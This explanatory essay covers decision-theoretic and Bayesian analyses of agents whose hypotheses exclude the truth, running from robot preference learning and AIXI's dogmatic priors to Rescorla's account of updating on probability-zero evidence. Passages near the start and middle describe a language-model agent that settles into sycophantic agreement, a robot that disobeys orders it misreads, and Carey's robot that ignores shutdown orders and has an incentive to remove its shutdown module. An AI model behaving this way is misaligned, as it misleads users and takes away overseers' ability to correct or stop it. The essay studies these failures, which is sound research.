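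Suppose users approve of 90% of honest corrections and 60% of agreeable answers. An agent that always agrees sees 60% approval, infers that honesty would get 40%, and goes on agreeing. Even if it tried honesty one time in ten and saw the 90% approval, its best-fitting hypothesis would still put agreement ahead, at 55% to 45%. At these rates, an agent that starts out honest stays honest. If the true rates are instead 40% for honesty and 20% for agreement, the agent switches back and forth, because whatever it is doing looks worse than the alternative. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only stable outcome when users approve of more than half of the honest answers and fewer than half of the agreeable ones. If the agent's model were correct, honesty would only need to get more approval than agreement.

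They also ran experiments on six families of language models and report that the models behaved as predicted. This is weaker evidence about the cause, since a model could behave this way without having hypotheses of the kind they describe.

### Noticing that nothing fits

Robotics researchers had already tried to make robots notice when none of their hypotheses is right. Two papers, from 2017 and 2020, represent an objective as a weighted sum of features, such as a cup's height above a table. The robot learns the weights, but its designers choose the features. If they leave one out, all of the robot's hypotheses give that feature a weight of zero.

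Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated a human who orders one of ten actions and a robot that either obeys or does what it thinks the human would like better. Each action had ten features, and the simulation randomly drew their values and the weight the human gave each one. The human made mistakes, more often when less was at stake. They proved that a robot with a correct model does at least as well by acting on its own estimate as by obeying every order. But in the simulations, a robot whose model lacked some features could do worse than a blindly obedient one. It also disobeyed more than it should have, because it couldn't see the reasons for some orders and took them for mistakes. A robot whose model had superfluous features obeyed more than one with the correct model, and still did better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues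 conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

Milli and colleagues' test for missing features uses a robot that adopts whichever weights best explain the orders so far. After a single order, this robot should nearly always agree with it, because some set of weights will usually make that order the best choice. Disagreement therefore suggests that the robot is missing features. For example, suppose the robot sees the features of three actions as (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the human orders the second action. No weights make that action better than both of the others. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless and checks whether it would have disagreed with each one taken alone. If it would have disagreed with too many, it keeps obeying permanently. This robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none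 were. The test relies on the robot's using best-fitting weights. A full Bayesian robot would instead average over all its hypotheses, and Milli and colleagues say it is unclear what simple test would work for it.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a more Bayesian method. The robot has credences about the weights and about a number β, its "situational confidence", which measures how closely the person's behaviour follows the weights. If some set of weights explains what the person does, the robot infers a high β for those weights. If none does, it infers a low β for all of them, and the person's behaviour hardly changes its credences about the objective.

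Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right objective with high confidence. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, which was not one of the features, the robot assigned almost equal probability to the objectives and had low confidence in all of them.

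The method failed when the person started from a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body now also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred from one of them, with high confidence, that avoiding the laptop was what mattered.

In a further study, 12 participants pushed the arm to correct it while it moved. Bobu and colleagues compared their robot with one that treated every push as being about a feature it knew. When the push was about an unknown feature, their robot came significantly closer to the intended behaviour (p = 0.001). There was no significant difference when the feature was known. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task. The last result makes sense, because the method prevents mistaken learning but does not teach the robot what the person meant.

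A robot that has noticed the problem must still decide what to do. Milli and colleagues' robot obeys. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot might stop and ask, or ignore the correction if it is physically assisting someone. Ignoring a push on a coffee cup may be harmless, but a robot that ignored shutdown orders for the same reason would behave like Carey's faulty robot.

### Wrong models of the human

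A robot with all the right features can still misread people if it is wrong about how their behaviour depends on what they want. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that outside narrow domains no model of human behaviour will be completely right. They work out which errors are harmless, for example because the robot still ranks all possible courses of action correctly. They don't analyse behaviour to which the robot's model gives probability zero, because algorithms differ in how they respond to it.

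*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarizes the discouraging theoretical results. In general, a robot can't work out from behaviour alone both what people want and how their wants shape their behaviour. If it assumes a wrong model of how wants shape behaviour, it will almost always infer a wrong objective. When actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred objective. The paper proposes learning the connection between behaviour and objective from data instead of assuming it.

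Two papers relax some of the usual assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lets the human's behaviour change as the human learns, whereas earlier methods assumed it was fixed. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when the demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the objective, the learned objective carries over to new settings about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour would. This guarantee holds only if the set of objectives the robot considers includes one that is close to the true objective and explains everything the demonstrator does.

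*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) tests a learner with several kinds of unsuitable feature set. In one test, the learner could not adjust the three features that carried about 80% of the weight. It scored −141.4, against −153.2 for a simpler baseline. But the experimenters had fixed those weights at their true values, so the test shows only that the learner can cope when it cannot adjust some correct weights, which is much easier than coping with wrong ones.

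### Considering more hypotheses

In the coin example, a wider set of hypotheses easily solves the problem. Suppose the agent had reserved a credence of one in a thousand for "some other bias", spread evenly from 0 to 1. Its credence in this hypothesis would be about 10% after nine heads in ten tosses, and about 95% after eighteen in twenty. Cromwell's rule recommends keeping this kind of reserve.

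Objectives are harder to list than biases. Carey objects that a system would be safe in this way only if it were uncertain about everything that could matter, and that Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Real systems would have to use approximations, which can contain their own errors.

The computational part of this objection has become weaker since 2017. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a player build a house in a version of Minecraft without telling it which house the player had in mind. There were more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. They first trained the assistant with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, but most of its early guesses about where to put blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Their method instead trains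 a neural network to predict the player's actions and the rewards, and uses these predictions to plan ahead. They tested both methods with a simulated player and houses that the assistant had not seen in training.

| Assistant | Share of house completed | Player's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| Basic PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
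| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant also saved real players a significant number of actions. It learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other excess blocks. A robot can therefore be usefully uncertain over an enormous set of objectives, at least approximately.

But all of those objectives are arrangements of blocks. If a player would rather build the roof without help, that preference is not among the 10^400, and the assistant would have to interpret the player's annoyance as evidence about where the blocks should go. Even a set this large can leave out the true objective.

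A larger set of hypotheses also makes it harder to notice that the true one is missing. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem, because with enough hypotheses, one will usually explain whatever a person has just done. The robot then needs many varied observations to tell that no single hypothesis explains them all.

Some errors remain under both remedies. Carey imagines a robot whose programmers mistakenly gave one label to two actions, one good and one bad. The human always orders the good action. The robot predicts the label perfectly, passes Milli and colleagues' test, and then performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will never obey a shutdown order. Giving the robot more hypotheses about what the human wants would not help, because the error is in how it describes what the human does.

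Carey prefers to rely on a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that overrides the rest of the system even when the prior, the objective and the list of actions are all wrong. Designers would then have to get only that module right. But the robot must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and in Carey's game a gain of 0.01 was enough to create such an incentive.

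## An ideal agent whose beliefs keep it from gathering evidence

AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate. It therefore comes close to considering every possible hypothesis, which would guarantee that the true one was included. With some priors, though, it keeps a false belief for ever because it never takes the action that would reveal the mistake.

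### AIXI and its prior

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. AIXI's "universal prior" gives an environment ν a weight of 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another gets about a thousandth of its weight. No computable environment gets zero, so AIXI obeys Cromwell's rule for all of them. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) connects this with Epicurus's principle of keeping every hypothesis that is consistent with the observations.

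AIXI conditionalises on what it observes and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that this is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior, though some may do better in particular environments.

No computer could run AIXI exactly. The standard theory also treats the agent as separate from the world it models. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines what goes wrong when the agent is part of that world. AIXI is still useful for asking which failures would remain if an agent had unlimited computing power.

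AIXI has a fixed objective, like the chess program described earlier. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's rewards with a utility function over whole histories, and shows that a best policy exists if that function is continuous (roughly, if differences in the distant future matter very little). Because the objective is fixed in both versions, AIXI's mistakes are about how the world will respond to its actions, but the same kind of mistake can stop an agent from finding out what people want.

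### A question the agent never asks

Suppose an assistant follows a routine of never asking its user questions, which earns it an average reward of 0.5. It assigns 0.9 credence to the hypothesis that asking any question will lead to a reward of 0 forever, perhaps because the user will throw the assistant away. It assigns the other 0.1 to the hypothesis that asking a question will lead to a reward of 1 forever, because the assistant will learn what the user wants.

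Asking is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the assistant doesn't ask. It would ask only if its credence in the punishment fell below 0.5. As long as it doesn't ask, the two hypotheses predict the same rewards, so nothing it sees changes the odds between them, and its credence in the punishment is still 0.9 after a million steps.

A single question could correct the assistant. If the reward were 1, its credence in the punishment would drop from 0.9 to 0, because the punishment hypothesis gave that reward zero probability. The assistant had given this result a probability of 0.1, so ordinary conditionalisation applies. Carey's faulty robot received orders to stop and explained them away, whereas the assistant would update correctly on the evidence, but its own choices keep it from getting that evidence.

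If the assistant could learn for free which hypothesis was true, it would expect to earn 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so the information is worth 0.05 to it. But it can find out only by asking, which it expects to reduce its reward by 0.4, so it doesn't ask. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which covers only free observations.

The punishment has to last to keep the assistant from asking. Suppose it took away only one step's reward, after which the assistant could return to its routine, and that each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. Asking would then be worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.505, slightly more than the routine's 0.5, so the assistant would ask.

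### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI can get into the same position. For any computable policy π, however bad, and any ε > 0, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's only optimal action is the one π prescribes. This holds while AIXI has followed π so far and an ordinary universal prior would give an expected average reward above ε for continuing. The prior still gives every computable environment a positive probability. They call it a dogmatic prior, because AIXI follows π to avoid "hell" (a reward of 0 forever).

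The proof builds the prior from an ordinary universal mixture ξ, which is the weighted average of all computable environments.

1. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 for ever once it departs. Since π is computable, ν is one of the environments AIXI considers.
2. Mix the two, with a share of 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. Every computable environment keeps some weight through ξ.
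3. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees. Its credences in the two therefore never change.
4. Following π is worth more than ε, by assumption. Departing earns nothing if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

With ε = 0.01, AIXI starts out about 99% confident that departing from π leads to hell, and it will abandon π only if it expects a value of less than about 0.01 from following it. Step 3 also implies that people can't persuade AIXI that departures are harmless. It would learn nothing about ν from any number of messages saying so, because ν and ξ give those messages exactly the same probability.

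Leike and Hutter give examples of how badly AIXI can do. When it is rewarded for each digit of a binary sequence it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. It can also keep pulling one arm of a slot machine when another pays more. An AIXI that maximized only its next reward would succeed at the prediction task, because threats about the future could not affect it.

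Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these priors are artificial, but it is hard to find a principle that excludes them. A program's length depends on the programming language, and the definition of AIXI doesn't say which language to use. The choice hardly matters for prediction alone, since changing the language changes the number of errors only by a constant, but it can determine how AIXI behaves. The language behind a dogmatic prior can even be easy to translate into and out of an ordinary one, so requiring this wouldn't exclude the prior. Translating in one direction takes about log₂(1/ε) bits, which is 7 for ε = 0.01, and the other direction takes little extra if π is as simple as "do nothing".

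A prior can stop an agent from exploring even if nobody designed it to. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a safe action that always pays 0.5 and a risky one that pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this time will never come. At the start, trying the risky action once is worth 0.5875, so the agent tries it. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, its credence that the risky action will never pay rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, which is less than the safe 0.5, so the agent never tries again.

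### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Game theorists call a stable situation of this kind a self-confirming equilibrium. In the definition given in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993), each player's strategy is a best response to their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens along the path of play but may be wrong about what would happen off it. For example, a firm might stay out of a market because it thinks the company already there would start a price war, when in fact that company would share the market peacefully. The firm would gain by entering, but because it never does, it sees nothing that contradicts its belief.

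The same happens to the nearly certain robot in the off-switch game, which acts without asking and so never observes the refusals that would change its beliefs. The sycophantic agent that Xu and colleagues modelled also saw only the results of its own choices, but none of its hypotheses was true. The firm and the assistant may have the true hypothesis in their priors and still never learn that it is true.

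*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) studies players who suspect that all their models are wrong. It proves that fewer combinations of actions can persist when players see more of what the others did, and that almost any combination can persist without this feedback. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) shows that any set of deterministic policies can be stable under some choice of the players' priors. It also finds that the expected value of information is often too small to overcome dogmatic beliefs, so agents need a separate reason to explore.

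### Making the agent explore

Thompson sampling can get such an agent to gather evidence. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current credences, rather than averaging over them all, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were certain, and then picks again. The assistant would pick "questions are welcome" one time in ten, so it would have a 99% chance of asking within 44 picks. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that such an agent eventually does about as well as possible in any environment to which its prior gives positive probability.

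Other agents explore differently and have slightly different guarantees. In the table, an agent's "shortfall" is the difference between its expected reward and the best policy's expected reward from the same position.

| Agent | How it explores | What happens to its shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Acts on a hypothesis picked at random | Its expected size goes to zero |
| BayesExp | Explores in bursts when it expects to learn enough | Its average over time goes to zero |
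| Inq | Explores more often when it expects to learn more | It goes to zero |
| AIQI | Takes a random action at a constant rate | It eventually stays at or below a chosen ε |

AIQI, the newest of these, predicts its own future rewards without a model of the environment. Kim and Lee (2026) introduced it in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. If each step's reward counts 90% as much as the one before and ε is 0.1, acting at random one time in a thousand is enough for the guarantee. The guarantee also requires AIQI's set of hypotheses to include the truth about its own rewards, a condition known as a "grain of truth". The randomness is essential because no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can meet this guarantee for any ε below 1/4. Kim and Lee also added random exploration to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own behaviour, and repaired an earlier proof about that agent, which had relied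 on unjustified assumptions.

A grain of truth is hard to arrange with several agents, because each agent must give positive probability to strategies that depend on what the others believe about it. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) constructed a large class of strategies that meets this requirement. Agents in this class that use Thompson sampling learn to play so that none could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone, even if they start out not knowing the rules of the game. The firm outside the market would therefore eventually learn that it should enter.

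A commenter in the forum discussion *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* objected that forced exploration is unnecessary with a good prior, because the agent explores sensibly by itself, and useless with a bad one, because some mistaken belief may outlast the exploration period and cause a disaster later. The objection is right about a period of fixed length, but the agents in the table never rule out exploring again, so for them a bad prior mostly causes delay. An assistant that gave "questions are welcome" a credence of one in a million would need a million picks on average before it asked. None of these guarantees puts a useful limit on the delay, so it could be longer than the agent lasts.

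Exploration also can't substitute for a positive prior. An assistant that gave the punishment a credence of exactly 1 would never pick the other hypothesis. If it asked a question by chance and received a reward of 1, ordinary conditionalisation would no longer apply.

### When a mistake is permanent

The assistant estimates that Thompson sampling is a bad idea, because it gives up a reward of 0.5 for a gamble worth 0.1. If the punishment is real, the assistant will suffer it for ever. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) writes that exploration gives up immediate rewards and can lead the agent into traps it can't escape.

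This doesn't violate the guarantees in the table, because they are defined by comparing the agent with the best policy from its current position. In a trap, every action is equally bad, so any action is optimal. Leike and colleagues add that an agent with such a guarantee has to explore all the traps, in case one contains treasure. They prove a stronger result for Thompson sampling, but only for environments in which the agent can recover from its mistakes. In those environments, its average loss per step compared with the best policy from the beginning goes to zero.

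Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of the warning. Suppose no course of action brings nearly the maximum reward forever, and an agent's shortfall from optimal performance is certain to go to zero in every computable environment. Then, for any given event, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent eventually becomes unable to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, "incapacitated".

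The proof reverses the argument behind the dogmatic prior. Suppose the agent stopped trying some action, such as jumping off a cliff. There is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen so far but in which one more jump brings the maximum reward for ever. An agent that must do well in every computable environment can't ignore this possibility, so it keeps jumping. If each jump has at least some fixed chance of destroying it, one of them eventually will. AIQI's guarantee is weaker, but it constantly takes random actions, so it will also eventually carry out any short sequence of actions that it repeatedly has the chance to perform. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues think AIXI's tendency to stop exploring seems reasonable.

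Mentee, an alternative to asymptotically optimal agents, explores by letting a mentor choose its actions for a while. It defers more often when it expects to learn more. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and it defers less and less. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but must be trustworthy enough not to cause a disaster. In a simple simulation with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both its mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

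*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) sets a stricter standard. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe should fall short of the mentor's by an amount that goes to zero as runs get longer. A small average loss isn't enough, because the agent's chance of surviving a whole run is the product of its chances at each step, so small risks add up.

If a mentor asked the user a question, the assistant would immediately learn that it was mistaken. But if the mentor also believed in the punishment and never asked, the assistant could match the mentor's performance perfectly and still never learn that the user welcomed questions.

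## A misread medical test: updating on evidence that had probability zero

An agent that learns something it had given a probability of zero can lose a certainty, but the ratio formula can't determine its new beliefs, because that would require dividing by zero. The agent may be able to use something else, such as a conditional probability it worked out earlier and kept. Rescorla shows how this could work with an example called False Alarm.

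### John reads the report twice

John is waiting for the result of a test for a rare disease, and thinks there is a 2.5% chance that he has it. The test is positive for 95% of people with the disease and for 5% of people without it. From these numbers John can work out three more:

- P(positive) = 0.025 × 0.95 + 0.975 × 0.05 = 0.0725
- P(disease given positive) = 0.02375 / 0.0725 = 19/58
- P(disease given negative) = 0.00125 / 0.9275 = 1/742

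He reads the report, becomes certain that the result is positive, and conditionalises. Later he rereads it and realises that he had misread a negative result.

| | Credence in "positive" | Credence in disease |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 0.0725 | 0.025 |
| After the first reading | 1 | 19/58 (about 33%) |
| After the second reading | 0 | 1/742 (about 0.13%) |

The ratio formula explains the first change but not the second. After the first reading, John gives "negative" a probability of 0, so he also gives "disease and negative" a probability of 0. Applying the formula would then mean dividing zero by zero, which is undefined.

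His other credences don't help either. John's credence in the disease has to be an average of his credences given each result, weighted by how probable he thinks each result is. After the first reading this comes to

19/58 = (19/58 × 1) + (P(disease given negative) × 0).

Any number in the last bracket satisfies the equation, because John multiplies it by zero. Rescorla points out that 0.5, 0.9999 or even 1 would fit just as well as 1/742. If John were free to choose the number, he could conclude from a negative test that he certainly has the disease.

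### Keeping the old conditional probabilities

Rescorla's solution is a norm called Rigidity. If an agent's credences change only because it has become more or less sure of the answer to some question, its credences given each possible answer should stay the same. Here the question is whether the test was positive. John learns nothing new about how often people with negative results have the disease when he finds out the answer, so he should keep the figure of 1/742. He got this figure from the ratio formula before the first reading, when he still thought both results possible, so he has no arbitrary choice to make.

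John can use his stored figures as often as he needs. Rescorla proves that, under mild conditions, they still average out correctly after each update. If a third reading showed the test was positive after all, John would go back to 19/58.

Rigidity applies only if the new answer is the sole cause of the change. Rescorla, in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, shows why with an example, retold here with a vase. You think the vase is blue with probability 1/4, green with probability 1/4 and some other colour with probability 1/2. Someone has also tossed a fair coin. A glimpse in poor light makes you certain that the vase is blue or green, and 99% sure that it is green. Your credence in "the vase is green and the coin landed heads" should now be 99/200. Conditionalising on "blue or green" would make it only 1/4, because you also learned from the glimpse which of the two colours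 was more likely. In the same way, if John also learned from his second look that the laboratory had used a faulty batch of tests, he shouldn't simply adopt 1/742.

John's first certainty was false, and some philosophers define conditionalisation so that it covers only true evidence. Rescorla objects that scientists conditionalise on instrument readings and carbon dates, any of which could be wrong. The usual betting argument for conditionalisation also assumes true evidence. *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization* (Rescorla, 2023) extends that argument to a class of cases in which the evidence may be false and may have had a probability of zero. In these cases too, only agents who conditionalise are safe from a series of bets that guarantees a loss.

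### The vaccine and the liar

A person can also lose a certainty when no one has misread anything. In another of Rescorla's examples, a rabid dog bites Pierre in nineteenth-century Paris on his 35th birthday. As far as Pierre knows, rabies is always fatal, so he becomes certain that he will die before he is 37. A week later he learns that Louis Pasteur has invented a vaccine, and gets vaccinated. His credence that he will die before 37 falls from 1 to 1/2.

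Pierre had given "I will get an effective vaccine" a probability of zero. But he had a credence of 1/2 in dying if he was infected and vaccinated, and he can use this credence once the vaccine turns up. In his case, the later question (was he infected, and was he vaccinated?) includes the earlier one, and a more general version of Rigidity covers such cases. If Pierre had given the vaccine a probability of one in a thousand, his credence in dying would have been 0.9995, so he would never have been certain of it.

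Rescorla also describes a case that the method doesn't cover. Jane, a scientist, becomes certain of a measurement that her laboratory assistant reports. The report happens to be correct, but she then learns that the assistant is a habitual liar. She should become less sure of the measurement, but "the assistant is a liar" doesn't answer the question of what the measurement was. Her stored credences are each conditional on a possible measurement, so she can't use them to work out how to divide her credence among the measurements. More generally, the method doesn't help when an agent becomes certain of something true and later learns another truth that undermines its reasons for the first belief.

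This is a serious gap, because people often learn that a source is unreliable without learning the truth. If Jane had given any positive probability to "the assistant is a liar" after becoming certain of the measurement, ordinary conditionalisation would keep her certain of it.

Skyrms had earlier suggested that an agent could keep a full record of its former probabilities and strike out any evidence it no longer trusted. Jane could then return to the credences she had before the report. Rescorla replies that Skyrms doesn't explain what would lead her to strike out the report, and admits that Rigidity doesn't either. A full record also contains more than John needs, and it doesn't help when the evidence had probability zero from the start, because the old probabilities then don't determine the new ones.

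### Exact measurements

Evidence with a probability of zero is common in science. An astronomer who measures an asteroid's velocity could get any value on a continuous scale. At most ten of those values can each have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can each have 1/100 or more, and so on, so nearly all of them must have a probability of zero. Andrei Kolmogorov, who laid the mathematical foundations of modern probability theory in 1933, worked out a way to update on such values. Rescorla calls this rule Kolmogorov conditionalisation, and John's second update is a simple case of it.

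Kolmogorov treated a piece of evidence as one of many possible answers to a question. The agent needs a set of credences for each answer, and these must average to its present credences, as John's did. When every answer has a positive probability, only the ratio formula meets this requirement.

One of Rescorla's examples can be restated with a dart that is sure to hit a square board one metre wide. On the left half of the board, the dart is equally likely to land anywhere. On the right half, it is three times as likely to land in the lower half as in the upper half. Before the throw, you give zero probability to its landing exactly 70 centimetres from the left edge. You are therefore certain that it won't land on the lower half of the vertical line at 70 centimetres. Then you learn that it did land on that line. You should now be 75% confident that it landed on the lower half, so your credence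 that it didn't falls from 1 to 1/4.

Not every certainty can be overturned by an exact measurement, though. If an agent is certain of H, its credences in H given the possible measurements must average 1. None can be more than 1, so all must equal 1, except perhaps for a set of measurements with a total probability of zero. For example, you were also certain that the dart would hit the board, and you remain certain after learning its exact distance from the left edge. A robot certain of its objective will likewise remain certain after almost every reading it expects from a continuous sensor.

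Kolmogorov's rule has technical problems as well. In *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, Rescorla lists three:

- In some unusual cases, no suitable set of conditional credences exists.
- When the rule does go beyond the ratio formula, infinitely many sets satisfy it, so the agent needs a further norm such as Rigidity or a natural way to choose.
- Some sets of credences satisfy the averaging requirement but ignore the evidence. For example, someone who learns the exact value of a number between 0 and 1 might leave all their credences unchanged, including the credence of zero in the value they have just learned.

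Rescorla thinks the first and third problems rarely if ever arise in practice.

### The same fact, two answers

Stranger still, under Kolmogorov's rule the right response to a fact can depend on which question the fact answers. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, explains this with a point chosen at random on a globe. About 13% of the globe's surface lies within 30 degrees of a pole, and 50% lies within 30 degrees of the equator. But if you draw a circle around the globe through both poles, a third of its length lies in each region.

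Suppose you learn that the point lies on one particular circle through the poles. If you learned this by asking which of these circles it was on, your credence that it is near a pole should stay at 13%. The circles differ only in direction, so each answer should change your credence by the same amount, and the changes must average to zero.

If we redraw the map so that the new poles lie where this circle crossed the old equator, the parts of the circle near the old poles are now near the new equator. If you had asked which of the new circles the point was on, and heard that it was this one, your credence that it lies on those parts should be 50%. Before, it was 13%, even though the circle and the parts are the same.

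Some statisticians find this unacceptable, because a person who learns a fact has to know what to believe without being told which question it answers. Easwaran replies in *Partition-Sensitivity for Conditional Probabilities* that whenever conditional probability matters, there is a natural set of possible answers. In an experiment, for example, the set-up determines what the scientist might have observed.

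A simpler puzzle makes this reply more convincing. Two of three prisoners will be executed, and a guard knows which two. The third prisoner asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard names the first. The guard could have named someone whoever the survivor was. If the guard chooses at random when both of the others will die, the third prisoner's chance of survival stays at 1/3. The prisoner would wrongly raise it to 1/2 by counting the two remaining possible survivors without considering what else the guard might have said.

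### Popper functions

The main alternative, associated with the philosopher Karl Popper, gives every pair of claims a single conditional probability, whatever the question. Instead of calculating P(A given B) from other probabilities, a Popper function takes it as basic. An ordinary probability is then a probability given something trivially true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Popper Functions* lists six conditions that such a function must meet. The most important is a version of the ratio formula that multiplies where the original divides:

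P(A and B, given C) = P(A given B and C) × P(B given C).

Suppose an agent is certain that a coin is two-headed. It gives tails a probability of zero, but it can still have credences about what would be true if the coin were not two-headed, such as 0.9 that it would be fair and 0.1 that it would be two-tailed. On that supposition, "fair and tails" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and tails has a probability of 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. The multiplication rule then requires P(fair given tails) to be 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. If the coin lands tails, the agent gives up its certainty and becomes about 82% confident that the coin is fair.

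The agent can't choose this last number freely, since it follows from the agent's other conditional credences. But the agent's certainty about the two-headed coin doesn't determine the 0.9 and the 0.1. The agent must have had those credences already.

The globe is also a problem for a function of this kind, which can give only one probability for being near a pole given a particular circle. Suppose that probability is 1/3 for every circle through the poles, in proportion to length. Then your credence will rise from 13% to 33% whichever circle you hear about, and you know this before you ask. Someone who knew your updating rule could make money by betting with you before and after you hear the answer. Easwaran considers this kind of exploitation a reason, though not a decisive one, to prefer Kolmogorov's account.

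### Backup beliefs and infinitesimals

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, give an agent a ranked list of probability distributions. The agent chooses using the first distribution, turning to the second only to break ties and to the third only if a tie remains. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

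Their example is a die. The first distribution gives each of the six faces a probability of 1/6, and the second gives each of the twelve edges 1/12. A third can cover the eight corners. Suppose the agent can choose between a bet that pays $1 if the die lands on face 1 and a bet that pays $1 if it lands on face 2 or any edge. The bets are equally good under the first distribution, so the second breaks the tie in favour of the bet that includes the edges. If the first bet paid $1.01, the agent would choose it, because the second distribution matters only when the bets tie under the first.

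When the agent receives evidence, it discards every distribution that gave the evidence a probability of zero and conditionalises the others as usual. If it learns that the die didn't land on a face, it discards the first distribution, and the edges become its main possibility. If it learns only that the die landed on face 1 or on an edge, it keeps the first distribution, which gave that evidence a probability of 1/6. Its main distribution then gives face 1 a probability of one, and the edges matter only for breaking ties.

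Blume and colleagues prove that infinitesimals can represent the same preferences. An infinitesimal is a number greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If the die has an infinitesimal probability ε of landing on an edge, the ratio formula works without dividing by zero. For example, the probability of a particular edge, given that the die landed on an edge, is (ε/12)/ε = 1/12.

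An agent with an infinitesimal doubt ε has credence 1 − ε in the favourite, so it is not quite certain. But ordinary evidence moves it no more than it would move a certain agent. If an observation favours the rival by a million to one, the rival's odds rise from roughly ε to roughly a million times ε, which is still smaller than every ordinary positive number. The rival can overtake the favourite only if the observation had zero or infinitesimal probability under the favourite. Easwaran regards using infinitesimals as effectively equivalent to letting the probability be zero.

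### Should anything possible get zero?

Infinitesimals appeal to defenders of Regularity, the norm that only impossible claims should get a credence of zero. Tang's *Regularity Reformulated* gives three reasons people have offered for this norm. First, evidence never puts a claim that could be false beyond all doubt, so no one should be certain of it. Second, being certain of such a claim seems closed-minded. Lewis called it "a firm resolve to never change your mind no matter what". Third, certainty invites bad bets. Someone certain of a claim will see nothing wrong with a bet that pays nothing if the claim is true and costs them their house if it is false.

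The norm's meaning depends on what counts as possible. If "possible" means logically possible, the norm forbids people from being certain even that they exist, since their not existing would not be a contradiction. If it means compatible with what a person knows, the norm is too weak. Someone who knows that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE could be certain of it, which is the kind of overconfidence the norm was supposed to forbid.

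Continuous quantities are a problem for Regularity on most readings, because an exact value, such as a coin's exact bias, can be possible but have probability zero. A defender can reply that each value has an infinitesimal probability, not zero. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that this doesn't work in general. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever.

1. Let p be the probability that every toss lands heads, and q the probability that every toss after the first lands heads. The first toss lands heads half the time, whatever the others do, so p = q/2.
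2. The tosses after the first are also an endless series of fair tosses, one second apart. They only start a second later, which shouldn't affect their chances. So q = p.
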